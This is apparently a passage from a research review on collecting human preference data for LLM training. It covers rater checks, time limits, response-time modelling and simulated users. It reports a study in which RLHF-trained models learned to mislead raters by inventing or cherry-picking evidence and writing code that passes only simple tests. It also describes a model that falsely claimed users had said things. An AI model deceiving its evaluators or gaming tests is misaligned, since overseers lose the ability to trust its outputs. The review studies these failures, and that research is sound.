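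An experiment with 90 raters compared two kinds of golden questions, which have known correct answers: realistic pairs and standard attention checks that tell the rater which option to select. Researchers split the raters by whether they had answered all the golden questions correctly, then compared the two groups' accuracy on ordinary items. The gap was larger with the realistic pairs. Attention checks are easy to recognise, so a careless rater can pass them and go back to clicking at random.

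Golden questions, which have a answer assumed to be correct, can identify people who aren't trying, but they can't show whether someone answers difficult questions reliably. They resemble the kidney pairs on which nearly everyone agreed. People were 99% consistent on those pairs but much less consistent on the controversial ones. If the assumed answer comes from a reward model, the check may also penalise a careful rater with unusual tastes. Liu and colleagues suggest that experts review the selected pairs, which would catch some of these cases.

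A developer can also pay a bonus to raters who pass. Liu and colleagues show mathematically that this works less well than it might seem, because raters who know they will probably pass can reduce their effort until they only just pass. The bonus therefore becomes a more accurate reward for effort as the developer adds golden questions, but much more slowly than ordinary statistics would predict.

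Paying raters in proportion to measured quality should work better than a pass-or-fail bonus. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares each payment scheme with an ideal in which the company could observe a rater's effort directly. With n checked items, the shortfall from that ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) for the bonus and 1/n for proportional pay. By these formulas, going from 25 checks to 100 cuts the shortfall by about 58% with the bonus and 75% with proportional pay, though the formulas are strictly valid only for large n.

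The same paper proposes measuring quality by whether raters agree with themselves, since experts may have different tastes. But paying for self-consistency also rewards anyone who adopts a simple rule. A rater who always picks the longer reply will be perfectly consistent without reading either one. Mixing in a few golden questions where the shorter reply is clearly better would expose such a rater.

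None of these checks identifies a sincere, attentive rater who has misunderstood the question. To catch such misunderstandings, the developer can tell people what the system has concluded from their answers and let them correct it. How much this helps depends on what people see. The window in the kidney study only restated the choice, and almost nobody changed it. The system that Wojtowicz and colleagues tested showed people what their choices seemed to imply about their values, and their corrections improved predictions on moral dilemmas.

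People can judge a specific consequence more easily than a general summary. For example, a user who eats fish but no other meat will agree if the assistant says "You don't eat meat", but will probably object if it says "I'll leave out the salmon".

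## What does time pressure do to raters?

People contradict themselves even when nobody hurries them, and paid raters often work against a timer. A shorter time limit gives the developer more labels for the same money, but raters make more mistakes. If a model also asks them questions, reading and answering them uses up some of that time.

### How long do raters get?

Most public figures on raters' time limits come from workers who spoke to journalists. Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, reposted the newspaper's report on people who rate Google's Gemini models. One rater started with 30 minutes per task. About six months later, she had 15 minutes to read, fact-check and rate responses of roughly 500 words each, sometimes more.

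Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a communications specialist who worked on a project for a leading AI lab. Soon after she started, the client sharply cut the time for each task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over. The article doesn't give her time limit, but it notes that limits vary widely between clients. In 2023, raters of Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, had as little as three minutes, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*.

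A rater who reads 240 words a minute needs about four minutes to read two 500-word replies. A 15-minute limit leaves about 11 minutes for checking facts, but a three-minute limit is too short to finish reading.

These accounts come from a few workers and don't show what is average among raters. Their ratings also may not have trained any model. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* reports that Google told the Guardian the ratings help measure its systems but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models".

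### More time or more labels?

*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, asks whether training gets better or worse when raters have more time to reflect but produce less data as a result. The agenda cites no experiment that answers this, but a calculation with assumed error rates shows what the answer depends on.

Suppose either of two replies is equally likely to be the better one. A label that is always right provides 1 bit. If raters are wrong with probability e, and their errors are independent, each label provides

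1 − H(e) bits, where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

| Time per label | Assumed error rate | Labels per hour | Bits per label | Bits per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 30% | 120 | 0.12 | 14 |
| 60 seconds | 20% | 60 | 0.28 | 17 |
| 120 seconds | 15% | 30 | 0.39 | 12 |

The best pace lies between the extremes. Raters with no time to read can only guess, so their labels provide no information, however many they produce. Past a certain point, extra time reduces the number of labels without reducing errors. But the best pace depends heavily on the error rates. If raters got 25% of the 30-second labels wrong instead of 30%, those labels would provide 23 bits an hour, more than either slower pace. A developer would have to measure errors at several time limits before choosing one.

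A single time limit is also unlikely to be ideal for every pair. In its agenda, AISI cites research suggesting that people should decide quickly when a choice is very easy or very hard, presumably because more thought changes little in either case. AISI asks whether people do this when they judge AI outputs.

Adding raters doesn't make up for haste when haste makes them commit the same errors. Suppose 15 hurried raters judge each pair of replies, and each is wrong 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on about 5% of pairs. Now suppose a quarter of the pairs include a reply with a subtle mistake that leads 90% of hurried raters to choose wrongly, while only 10% choose wrongly on the other pairs. The average error rate is still 30% (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1), but the majority is now wrong on about 25% of pairs, and adding raters won't lower that. Giving them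 more time might, if it lets them find the mistake.

### What a question costs

Suppose each task also includes a clarifying question that takes 30 seconds to read and answer. Ignoring the value of the answer, raters working at the three paces in the table now provide about 7, 11 and 9 bits an hour. The fastest pace falls from second place to last because hurrying the judgment now saves a smaller share of the total time. If the question takes longer than about 90 seconds, the slowest pace becomes the best. With these error rates, a developer who adds questions has more reason to let raters judge slowly.

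The answer also has to make up for the time it takes. For raters who spend 60 seconds on each judgment, adding a question to every pair reduces output from 60 labels an hour to 40. For those 40 labels to provide as much information as the original 60 did (17 bits), the answers would have to lower the error rate from 20% to about 14%. If one answer about diet applies to ten pairs, the error rate only has to fall to about 19%. Questions with reusable answers therefore suit hurried raters better than a new question for every pair.

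A developer might instead add the question but keep the 60-second timer. Raters would then have 30 seconds left to judge the replies, which in this example raises their error rate to 30%. The rater's answer to the question would have to provide 0.16 bits just to replace the information lost from the label.

### A model that learned to mislead its raters

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found errors that many raters shared. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to check a model's answer to a question about a long passage. Ten students had ten minutes to check a program and could run their own tests on it. The outputs came from small language models before and after RLHF, on 250 questions for each task. The table shows how often people accepted wrong outputs.

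| Task | What the model's training rewarded | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage | Approval predicted from people who had no time limit | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passage | Approval predicted from votes on a public chatbot site | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Program | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

RLHF barely improved correctness. On the passage questions, the models learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. On the programming task, they wrote code that was harder to read but passed the simple tests that people tended to write. People accepted most of the wrong answers about passages, so a majority vote would often have confirmed them.

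The experiment can't show how much the time limits contributed, because Wen and colleagues didn't vary them. The model became misleading even with one reward model that was trained on judgments made without a time limit. Haste may have mattered more when people checked the results. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words) and would take more than 15 minutes to read at 240 words a minute, so in three minutes a reader could only search for the relevant part.

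Extra effort didn't solve the problem on the programming task either. The students spent slightly longer on the programs the model wrote after RLHF (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, but they still made more errors.

The models in this experiment had 7 billion parameters and are now several generations old, so the size of the effect may not apply to current ones. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes later theoretical work on the mechanism by Shapira and colleagues, who analysed when raters' bias towards agreeable replies enters the reward model and grows during training. That analysis concerns flattery, not time limits.

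### Can stress change what raters reward?

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that a rater's condition while working, such as sustained stress, could bias preference data in a similar way. They write the probability that someone in state s prefers reply y to reply y′ as

p_s(y over y′) = σ(r(y | s) − r(y′ | s))

Here σ is the Bradley-Terry curve and r(y | s) is the score a person in state s would give reply y. A reward model learns from the average over all the raters' states. Suppose, with invented numbers, that calm raters choose a plain reply over a comforting one 60% of the time and stressed raters choose it 40% of the time. If stressed raters provide 70% of the labels, raters choose the plain reply 46% of the time overall, and the reward model will score the comforting reply higher. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would not change this.

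The paper proposes a way to look for such an effect but doesn't report one. It contains a hypothesis, five predictions with thresholds for how large an effect should be, and a design for a pilot study. The proposed audit would search the output of public models for replies that validate a user's feelings early and strongly before giving any advice. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not yet shown that their measure of this style is reliable. A model could also have learned the style for another reason, such as its developer telling raters to reward warmth.

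Most public evidence of strain comes from people who label harmful content rather than people who compare replies. Preference datasets rarely record workload, breaks or time on task, so outsiders usually can't check whether a rater's choices change over a long shift. The hypothesis that strain changes raters' choices applies to short timers only if they add to the strain.

### What a quick choice can reveal

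Developers can learn something from how long a choice takes without asking raters for extra work. Psychologists describe quick choices with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until there is enough for one option. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, write the evidence after time τ as

E(τ) = rτ + B(τ)

where r is the difference in reward between the two replies and B(τ) is random noise. The person picks the first reply if the evidence reaches +a and the second if it reaches −a. The threshold a represents caution. When r is large, the evidence usually reaches a threshold sooner, so quick choices suggest strong preferences. The probability of choosing the first reply and the mean decision time are:

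P(first) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2ar))

E[T] = a tanh(ar) / r, or a² when r = 0

The choice formula is the Bradley-Terry model with a different scale. Now let Y be +1 when the person picks the first reply and −1 when they pick the second. The average of Y is tanh(ar), so dividing it by the mean time cancels the tanh term and recovers the reward difference:

E[Y] / E[T] = r / a

The next table sets a to 1 and gives times in the model's own units.

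| Reward difference r | Picks the better reply | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

When the difference rises from 3 to 4, the choices stay almost identical, but the mean response time falls by a quarter. Response times could therefore help show whether the 100 vegetarians in an earlier section preferred the curry to the stew by 6 points or by 10. Under this model, people with a 10-point preference would take about 40% less time to decide than people with a 6-point preference, if both groups were equally cautious. This holds only on average, because a person can also decide quickly by chance.

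### Tests with simulated and real response times

Simply dividing choices by times is fragile, because any error in the estimated mean time also distorts the reward. Sawarni and colleagues therefore make rough estimates of the reward difference, r̃, and the mean time, t. They then look for the reward difference r that minimises the average of

(Y − (T − t)r̃ − rt)²

The middle term corrects for choices that took more or less time than expected, so small errors in the rough estimates have very little effect on the final one. The method learned rewards more accurately than training on choices alone, both on synthetic data and on a public set of image pairs. But all the choices and times came from simulations of the drift-diffusion model, so these tests can't show whether real response times fit it.

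*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) makes a weaker assumption. It sorts choices within a group, such as one rater's choices, from fastest to slowest, then trains the reward model to predict larger score differences for the faster ones. With simulated response times, it needed only 61% to 83% as much data to match the accuracy of ordinary Bradley-Terry training.

Kaufmann and colleagues tried the method with real response times from MultiPref, the dataset of choices between chatbot replies discussed in the first section, and found no useful signal in them. They suspect that extra steps in the labelling task hid the signal, because raters also had to judge separate qualities and justify their choices. When the method instead used agreement between raters to measure the strength of a preference, it scored 3.0 percentage points higher on a separate benchmark than ordinary training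 did, so it can work when given a good signal of strength.

Sun, Xu and Wei had more success with real times in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026). Their model uses a few choices from a new kind of person to predict others, without retraining. They tested it on 42 people who chose between pairs of foods, knowing they would get a random food from the pair they chose. The table shows the accuracy for participants left out of the training data.

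| Earlier choices the model could read | Choices only | Choices and times |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58.1% | 60.5% |
| 8 | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| 16 | 63.1% | 70.5% |

On synthetic data, response times raised the accuracy of a small language model, GPT-2, from 69.4% to 87.5% for kinds of people it had not trained on. For the kinds it had trained on, accuracy fell slightly, from 92.5% to 90.5%. Response times may therefore help most when a developer has little information about someone. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that response times may be hard to measure reliably in practice. Choosing between foods also involves much less reading than comparing chatbot replies.

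### What deadlines and long replies do to the signal

A deadline can make people decide on less evidence, which lowers a in the drift-diffusion model. With a reward difference of 1, lowering a from 1 to 0.5 cuts the mean decision time from 0.76 to 0.23 and the chance of picking the better reply from 88% to 73%. A developer who still assumes that a is 1 will calculate a reward difference of 2, so the hurried person's preference will look twice as strong as it is.

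If every rater lowers *a* by the same amount, only the scale of the rewards changes. But if time limits differ between raters, those with the tightest limits will seem to have the strongest preferences. ResponseRank avoids this problem by comparing each rater only with themselves, as long as their time limit doesn't change partway through.

A timer also cuts off the slowest decisions, which are often the close ones. Sawarni and colleagues cap very long decision times in part of their theory, which adds a bias that shrinks as the cap rises. A tight deadline acts as a low cap, so the bias could be large. Some people may also use all the time they have, whatever they think of the replies. Readers in Wen and colleagues' experiment took the full three minutes with both versions of the model, so their times would have been a poor measure of how sure they were.

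Long replies cause a different problem, because the recorded time includes reading. At 240 words a minute, a 600-word pair takes 50 seconds longer to read than a 400-word pair. That extra time could easily hide the difference between a firm choice and a hesitant one. Sawarni and colleagues note that reading time can depend on the text, and their method tolerates small errors in estimating it. Kaufmann and colleagues grouped MultiPref pairs by length, but the recorded times still weren't useful.

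A clarifying question would add another delay. To keep the timing signal usable, a developer would need to time the question and the choice separately, and preferably show the replies only after the rater has answered the question.

### Answering questions in a hurry

None of these experiments varied the time limit while a model asked raters questions, so we have to infer from other kinds of tasks how a deadline would affect their answers.

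Answering questions may leave raters with less attention for checking the reply. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people who had answered questions spent less time reading the reply, and a tight limit could shorten that reading further. But five minutes of GATE's questions improved predictions about articles, so useful answers don't always take long.

Time pressure probably affects raters more when a question takes more thought. Someone can say whether they eat meat in a few seconds, so a deadline should cause only occasional slips. Deciding how much longer they would cook for a better meal takes more thought. Under a deadline, they might give the first number that comes to mind, and the developer would record it with as much confidence as the answer about meat.

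To test how time pressure affects raters, a developer could randomly assign them limits of 30, 60 or 120 seconds, with and without a clarifying question, and ask some of them the same things again a week later without a limit. Comparing the two sets of answers would show which questions raters answer less well when rushed.

The model should also take into account how long a question takes when choosing what to ask. Expected information gain doesn't account for whether a question takes five seconds or a minute. For a rater on a timer, a question that provides 0.2 bits in ten seconds is a better use of time than one that provides 0.5 bits in sixty, as long as enough short questions remain.

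## Can simulated users replace people?

Most methods for training models to ask questions rely on simulated users, because they don't get tired or run out of time and a conversation with one costs a few cents. But comparisons with people show that simulated users usually say more, cooperate more and are easier to please. A model can still learn from them how to ask useful questions, but developers need answers from real people to find out what people want.

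### How a simulated user is built

A developer simulates a user by describing what the user wants in a language model's prompt. The description is either a persona, such as an astrophysicist preparing for a job interview, or a hidden intent, such as the exact question behind a vague one. The prompt also contains the conversation so far and usually some rules, such as answering only what the assistant asks.

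Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *SimulatorArena*, write the simulated user's message at turn t as a sample from

y_t ~ π_u(· | I, S, H_{t−1})

Here π_u is the language model that plays the user, I is what the user knows and wants, S is how the user writes, and H_{t−1} is the conversation so far. The assistant sees the conversation but not I, because it would have nothing to ask about if it could see I.

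Developers give simulated users three jobs, and each job requires a different kind of resemblance to people.

| Job | What has to match people |
|---|---|
| Answering questions during training | How much each answer reveals, how often answers are wrong, and how common each preference is |
| Scoring conversations to provide a reward | Which conversations get the higher scores |
| Testing the finished assistant | How often the assistant succeeds, or at least which of two assistants succeeds more often |

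A simulated user can be accurate enough for training but not for measuring satisfaction. If it rates every conversation one point higher than people would, a developer can't use it to estimate how satisfied people are. The error doesn't affect training, which depends only on which conversations score higher than others.

### Easier to serve than real customers

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles requests from airline passengers and online shoppers. Each of its 165 tasks has written instructions for the customer, such as to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. Normally a language model plays the customer. Zhou and colleagues also gave the instructions to people, and used GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout.

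People judged and tested the agent more harshly than most simulators did. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The table compares people's messages with those of GPT-4o, one of the simulators.

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
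| Switching to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers also tended to give their name, email address and order number all at once, while a real customer might say only that they need help with a return. This early disclosure is a serious problem for training a model to ask questions, because it leaves less to ask about. (Zhou and colleagues counted these features with word lists and search patterns, so the percentages are approximate.)

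An index from 0 to 100 combines six measures: four of behaviour, one of how closely the agent's success rates match, and one of ratings. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. The index hides large differences between the measures. GPT-5-mini scored 83.1 on clarification, close to the 88.0 for people, but only 39.4 on communication style, where people scored 87.4. More capable models were not reliably better at playing users, except in OpenAI's GPT series.

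Simulators also tended to rate the agent too highly. GPT-5.1 overstated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale and its overall quality by 18%, but slightly understated how well the agent completed the task. These averages are not enough to tell whether GPT-5.1 could supply a training reward, because they don't measure whether it ranks conversations in the same order as people do.

An automatic check can't easily replace people's ratings either. People considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench's check marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. Customers can't see the database that the check examines, so the disagreement doesn't show which judgment was right. But training on the check would favour different conversations from training on customers' judgments.

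The participants were acting out written instructions, which might have made them unlike real customers. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by starting from about 1,000 conversations that people had held with chatbots for their own purposes. The conversations covered 16 subjects, including travel, nutrition and job applications. Liu and colleagues summarised the task in each one and had seven simulators attempt it with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant.

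Simulated users wrote more than real users, who averaged 150 words per conversation. GPT-4o-mini averaged 418 when told simply to act as a human user, and GPT-5.2 averaged 2,102 when given a detailed persona. Simulated users also generally gave more praise and revealed more about their relationships and plans.

Simulated and real users also made different requests. For job applications, real users mostly asked the chatbot to write or edit something, while the GPT-4o-mini simulator tended to ask for advice on how to do it. An assistant trained with that simulator would practise mostly on requests that real users make less often. But the real conversations came from two older public collections, so they may not represent how people use chatbots now.

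### Who the simulator resembles

A simulator can also resemble some groups of people more than others. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, tested this with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They chose 18 of τ-bench's shopping tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels, ranging from tasks where the agent had failed in all five runs with a simulated customer to tasks where it had succeeded in all five. GPT-4o played both the agent and the simulated customer. Each participant tried four of the tasks with the same agent.

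To measure how well the simulated results predicted the real ones, the researchers calculated

calibration error = Σ w_i |s_i(people) − s_i(simulated)|

where s_i is the agent's success rate at difficulty level i and w_i is the share of the human conversations at that level. An error of 10 points means that the simulated success rate at a typical level was off by 10 percentage points.

| Participants | Success with people | Calibration error |
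|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| US, Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The top row shows that an average can be misleading. The six difficulty levels run evenly from 0% to 100%, so the average success rate with simulated customers is 50%, almost identical to the 50.6% with speakers of Standard American English. But the simulated rate was off by 11.7 points at a typical level, and the averages match because errors in opposite directions cancelled out.

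Some of the error comes from the study's design, because a task that failed in all five simulated runs can only look easier when people try it. With about 40 people in a group, even a simulator that matched them perfectly would show an error of roughly 5 points by chance.

The dialect gap is harder to dismiss because both groups drew from the same tasks. The difference in success was statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people aged 55 and over, the agent succeeded 52.1% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 33.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, although the second group had only 22 people. Differences in success between countries were not significant.

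Results also depend on which model plays the customer. On all 115 shopping tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer who upgraded the simulator partway through a project could mistake the higher success rate for an improvement in the assistant.

### What makes simulators agree with people?

Dou and colleagues looked for ways to narrow the gap. They collected 909 conversations in which 107 people worked with nine assistants on maths problems or documents such as emails and blog posts. Simulated users then attempted the same tasks, and GPT-4o rated the assistants. The researchers measured how closely GPT-4o's ranking of the assistants matched the ranking from people's ratings, using a rank correlation where 1 means identical order.

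With a basic prompt that told the simulator to reason before writing, the correlation was 0.61 for maths and 0.55 for documents. Adding a profile of the real user raised it to 0.77 and 0.70. GPT-4o wrote each profile by reading the person's conversation and recording traits such as message length, whether they asked for clarification and how they gave feedback. The researchers found some of these traits by having GPT-4o compare real conversations with simulated ones and list the differences.

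For maths, the simulator did best when the profile described only how the person interacted with the tutor. For documents, it also needed the person's preferences, background and writing style. Writing style alone made little difference, so a simulator doesn't have to copy people's grammar mistakes to be useful. Message length was a bigger problem. People averaged 15.5 words per message to the maths tutor, compared with 89.5 for the basic simulator and 23.5 for the best one with a profile.

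These results seem to conflict with those of Liu and colleagues, who found that detailed personas made simulators disclose personal information less realistically. On a measure where 0 means that simulated and real users disclosed the same kinds of personal information equally often, GPT-5.2's score worsened from 58.0 to 91.5 when it received a persona. The likely explanation is that Dou and colleagues' profiles recorded how a real person had communicated, while Liu and colleagues invented personas to suit the task, such as an adult newly diagnosed with diabetes, which gave the model facts to volunteer. STaR-GATE's personas are also invented biographies.

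The developer needs a conversation with a real person to write each profile. The experiment therefore shows that a simulator can imitate a user whose behaviour is already on record, but not that it can predict how a new user will behave.

The correlations also describe averages. Each of the 27 data points per task combines about 17 conversations with one assistant on one type of problem or document. A training reward has to score single conversations, which vary much more. Dou and colleagues found 34 cases in which two people had worked on the same maths problem with the same assistant. In 35.3% of them, only one of the two reached the right answer. The study therefore better supports using simulated users to rank assistants than using them to reward individual conversations.

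### How a simulator's faults enter training

When a simulated user tolerates behavior that people wouldn't, training can teach the assistant that behavior. This happened in an experiment by Bose and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning to train a model to ask about preferences. The simulated user was cooperative and added a sentence or two to each answer. The reward depended on how well the final reply suited the user.

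One simulated user was a 39-year-old maker of stringed instruments from Kraków. He wanted a medical case explained at his own pace, with the symptoms grouped into patterns. The model's first question began "You mentioned you have a social learning energy preference", which he had not mentioned. Its other four questions also referred to things he had supposedly said. The simulator's answers never corrected these claims, and four of the five were uninformative. None of the questions was about either of his actual preferences.

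The reward didn't penalise false claims about the conversation, and the simulator didn't correct them, so nothing in training pushed the model to stop making them. A real person would probably have said that they never mentioned those things.

In Bose and colleagues' main experiments, the model asked simulated users to rate named preferences from 1 to 5, and the users gave minimal answers. The example conversations from this version contain no invented statements, but the model asked eight users with entirely different preferences the same first three questions, and most of the answers in each conversation expressed no strong preference. Bose and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which came only at the end and didn't indicate which questions had helped, so making the simulator less talkative can't fix it.

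Some faults in a simulated user would be harder to spot in a transcript. Suppose it reveals every preference as soon as the assistant asks anything. "Can you tell me more?" would work as well as "Do you eat meat?", so training wouldn't favor the more precise question. But a real user might answer the vague question with "Not really", and the assistant would learn nothing about their preferences.

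The simulator doesn't always need to be a large model. Li and colleagues report that CIGAsk's main result held when they replaced GPT-4o with an open model about the same size as the one they were training. In CIGAsk, the simulator only has to pass on a given detail, such as the year of a financial figure. Playing a whole person is harder, and STaR-GATE's improvement shrank when smaller models played the user. Li and colleagues acknowledge that CIGAsk assumes a cooperative simulator that answers accurately, and that noisier human answers remain to be studied.

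### Why simulated answers are not new evidence

A simulated user's answer can come only from its description, the conversation and the tendencies of the model that plays it. Suppose a developer has 1,000 personas and wants to know how many users are vegetarian. Only 100 mention diet, and 20 of those are vegetarian. When the assistant asks the other 900 whether they eat meat, the model has to make up an answer. If 30% of those answers are vegetarian, the developer will count 290 vegetarians (20 + 270), or 29%.

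The true share among real people could be 5% or 50%, and the simulated answers wouldn't show which. Running the simulation a million times would only give a more precise estimate of how the model tends to answer.

A result from information theory, the data-processing inequality, makes this exact. Let θ be what a real person wants, c a persona based on that person, and y the simulated answers. If the simulator learns about the person only through c, then

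I(θ; y) ≤ I(θ; c)

where I is mutual information, which is the expected information gain about the first thing from learning the second. As with the judge model that labels pairs from a transcript, the answers can't contain more information about the person than the persona did. If the developer wrote the persona from a real transcript, the transcript is the evidence, and simulated answers based on it should not count as additional data.

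Despite this limit, an assistant can still learn *how* to ask questions from a simulator. When the reward is the share of hidden details that the assistant recovers, those details don't have to be what any real person wants. For example, the assistant can learn from a simulated vegetarian that asking about meat reveals a useful preference.

Learning *when* to ask is different because it depends on how common each preference is. Suppose the right dinner scores 1, the wrong one scores 0, and asking a question subtracts 0.05. If the assistant doesn't ask, it suggests beef. When 20% of users are vegetarian, asking raises the expected score by 0.15 (0.20 − 0.05). But if only 3% of the personas used in training are vegetarian, asking changes the expected score by −0.02 (0.03 − 0.05), and the assistant learns not to ask. Developers therefore need real data on how common preferences are, even if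 simulated users answer all the questions.

### Repairing the simulator

One fix is to limit what the simulator can say. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gave each simulated user a short list of the preferences needed to settle a vague request. For a request about senior employees, the list might define seniority by age and set a minimum. The simulator reveals a preference when the assistant asks about it or gives an answer that violates it. If the assistant asks about anything else, the simulator tells it to use its best judgment.

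Dutta and colleagues compared this design with an ordinary simulator, using either GPT-5 or the smaller Phi-4 as the user. The assistant was always GPT-5.4, and each simulator held 600 conversations. A language model judged the faults in the last three rows.

| | GPT-5, ordinary | GPT-5, limited | Phi-4, ordinary | Phi-4, limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant's accuracy | 63.2% | 61.7% | 45.4% | 62.2% |
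| Simulator went against its preferences | 5.3% | 1.0% | 7.1% | 4.9% |
| Simulator invented information | 0% | 0% | 11.0% | 0% |
| Simulator revealed too much | 3.1% | 1.7% | 2.7% | 0.3% |

With the ordinary design, the assistant seemed much worse when Phi-4 played the user, but with the limited design, its accuracy was nearly the same whichever model played the user. The limited design makes tests easier to reproduce and helps developers find specific faults. On one set of factual questions, for example, telling GPT-5.4 to ask whenever a request was ambiguous cut its wrong assumptions per conversation from 0.81 to 0.28 but raised its repeated questions from 0.12 to 1.83.

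The limited simulator is no more lifelike, nor did Dutta and colleagues intend it to be. Few people would correct every wrong assumption so precisely. The simulator checks only whether a question matches something on its list, so it also wouldn't challenge a question that began "You mentioned" and then cited something the user never said. A developer could catch these false claims by comparing each question with the transcript and penalising any that misreport what the user said.

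Another fix is to track what the user knows, as with the CoShop shoppers described earlier. In Dou and colleagues' maths profiles, each concept has one of four labels, from "knows well" to "not introduced". This should stop the simulated student from using knowledge that the real one lacked. But profiles that described only how the student interacted agreed better with people's ratings, so there is little evidence yet that tracking knowledge helps.

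Developers can also train a model on real users' messages. One such model, UserLM, came closest to real users on most of Liu and colleagues' measures. Its mix of praise, complaints and other feedback differed from real users' by 6.7 points, while the prompted models differed by 25 to 45 points. But UserLM had an advantage because it was trained on one of the two collections the test conversations came from.

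UserLM did worse in Zhou and colleagues' customer service tasks, scoring 62.0 on the index, compared with 71.2 for GPT-4o. It sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent instead of playing the customer. The three other models trained to imitate people also scored below GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues think these models had trouble following the detailed instructions for each task. A simulator that sounds like a user may therefore still fail to pursue a hidden intent, and training an assistant to ask questions requires a simulator that does both.

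Prompting a model with a description of its known faults didn't solve the problem either. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a persona based on the differences they had found and tested it on 50 tasks. Some of its behaviour became more human, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and its calibration error rose from 18 points to 29. The test was small, but it shows that correcting one behaviour can make others worse.

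Some of the simulated users described earlier were designed to be less helpful. They gave minimal answers, had limited patience or told the assistant to guess. They withheld information, but they didn't contradict themselves as people do.

A developer could add contradictions to a simulator based on measurements of real people. In the kidney studies, people were much less consistent on controversial pairs than on easy ones. A realistic simulator would therefore make more errors when two options are close, rather than erring at a constant rate. It could also change some preferences partway through a conversation. None of these studies tested whether training with such a simulator produces an assistant that works better with people.

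### Where people are still needed

The evidence is strongest for using simulated users to train an assistant when the reward depends on something the developer can check, such as how many hidden details the assistant recovered. The hidden-image assistant was trained this way and also worked with real people. However, that is one task with a clear target, so other uses need their own tests.

Simulated users can also help a developer compare many assistants cheaply. Suppose one assistant satisfies 70% of users and another 65%. A developer needs about 1,400 conversations with each assistant to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. At the costs Dou and colleagues report for maths tutoring, that would be about $7,500 per assistant with people and $130 with simulated users. But the simulated comparison may reliably detect a difference that doesn't exist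 for people, and it can't be trusted to estimate how often either assistant will succeed with people.

Using simulated users' satisfaction as a reward has less support, because simulated users agree best with people on averages over many conversations. Using them to choose questions for raters is also risky, as GATE's personas showed with moral views.

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare assistants broadly, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks. The set should cover every subject and include both easy and hard tasks, and the developer should report whether the assistants rank in the same order with people as with simulators. The developer shouldn't test a simulator on the conversations used to improve it, because it may only have learned to imitate those particular people. Because Seshadri and colleagues found a dialect gap, the developer should also recruit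 speakers of different dialects and report each group's results separately. For an assistant that asks questions, at least some participants should bring their own requests, since people who act out written instructions already know what they are supposed to want.
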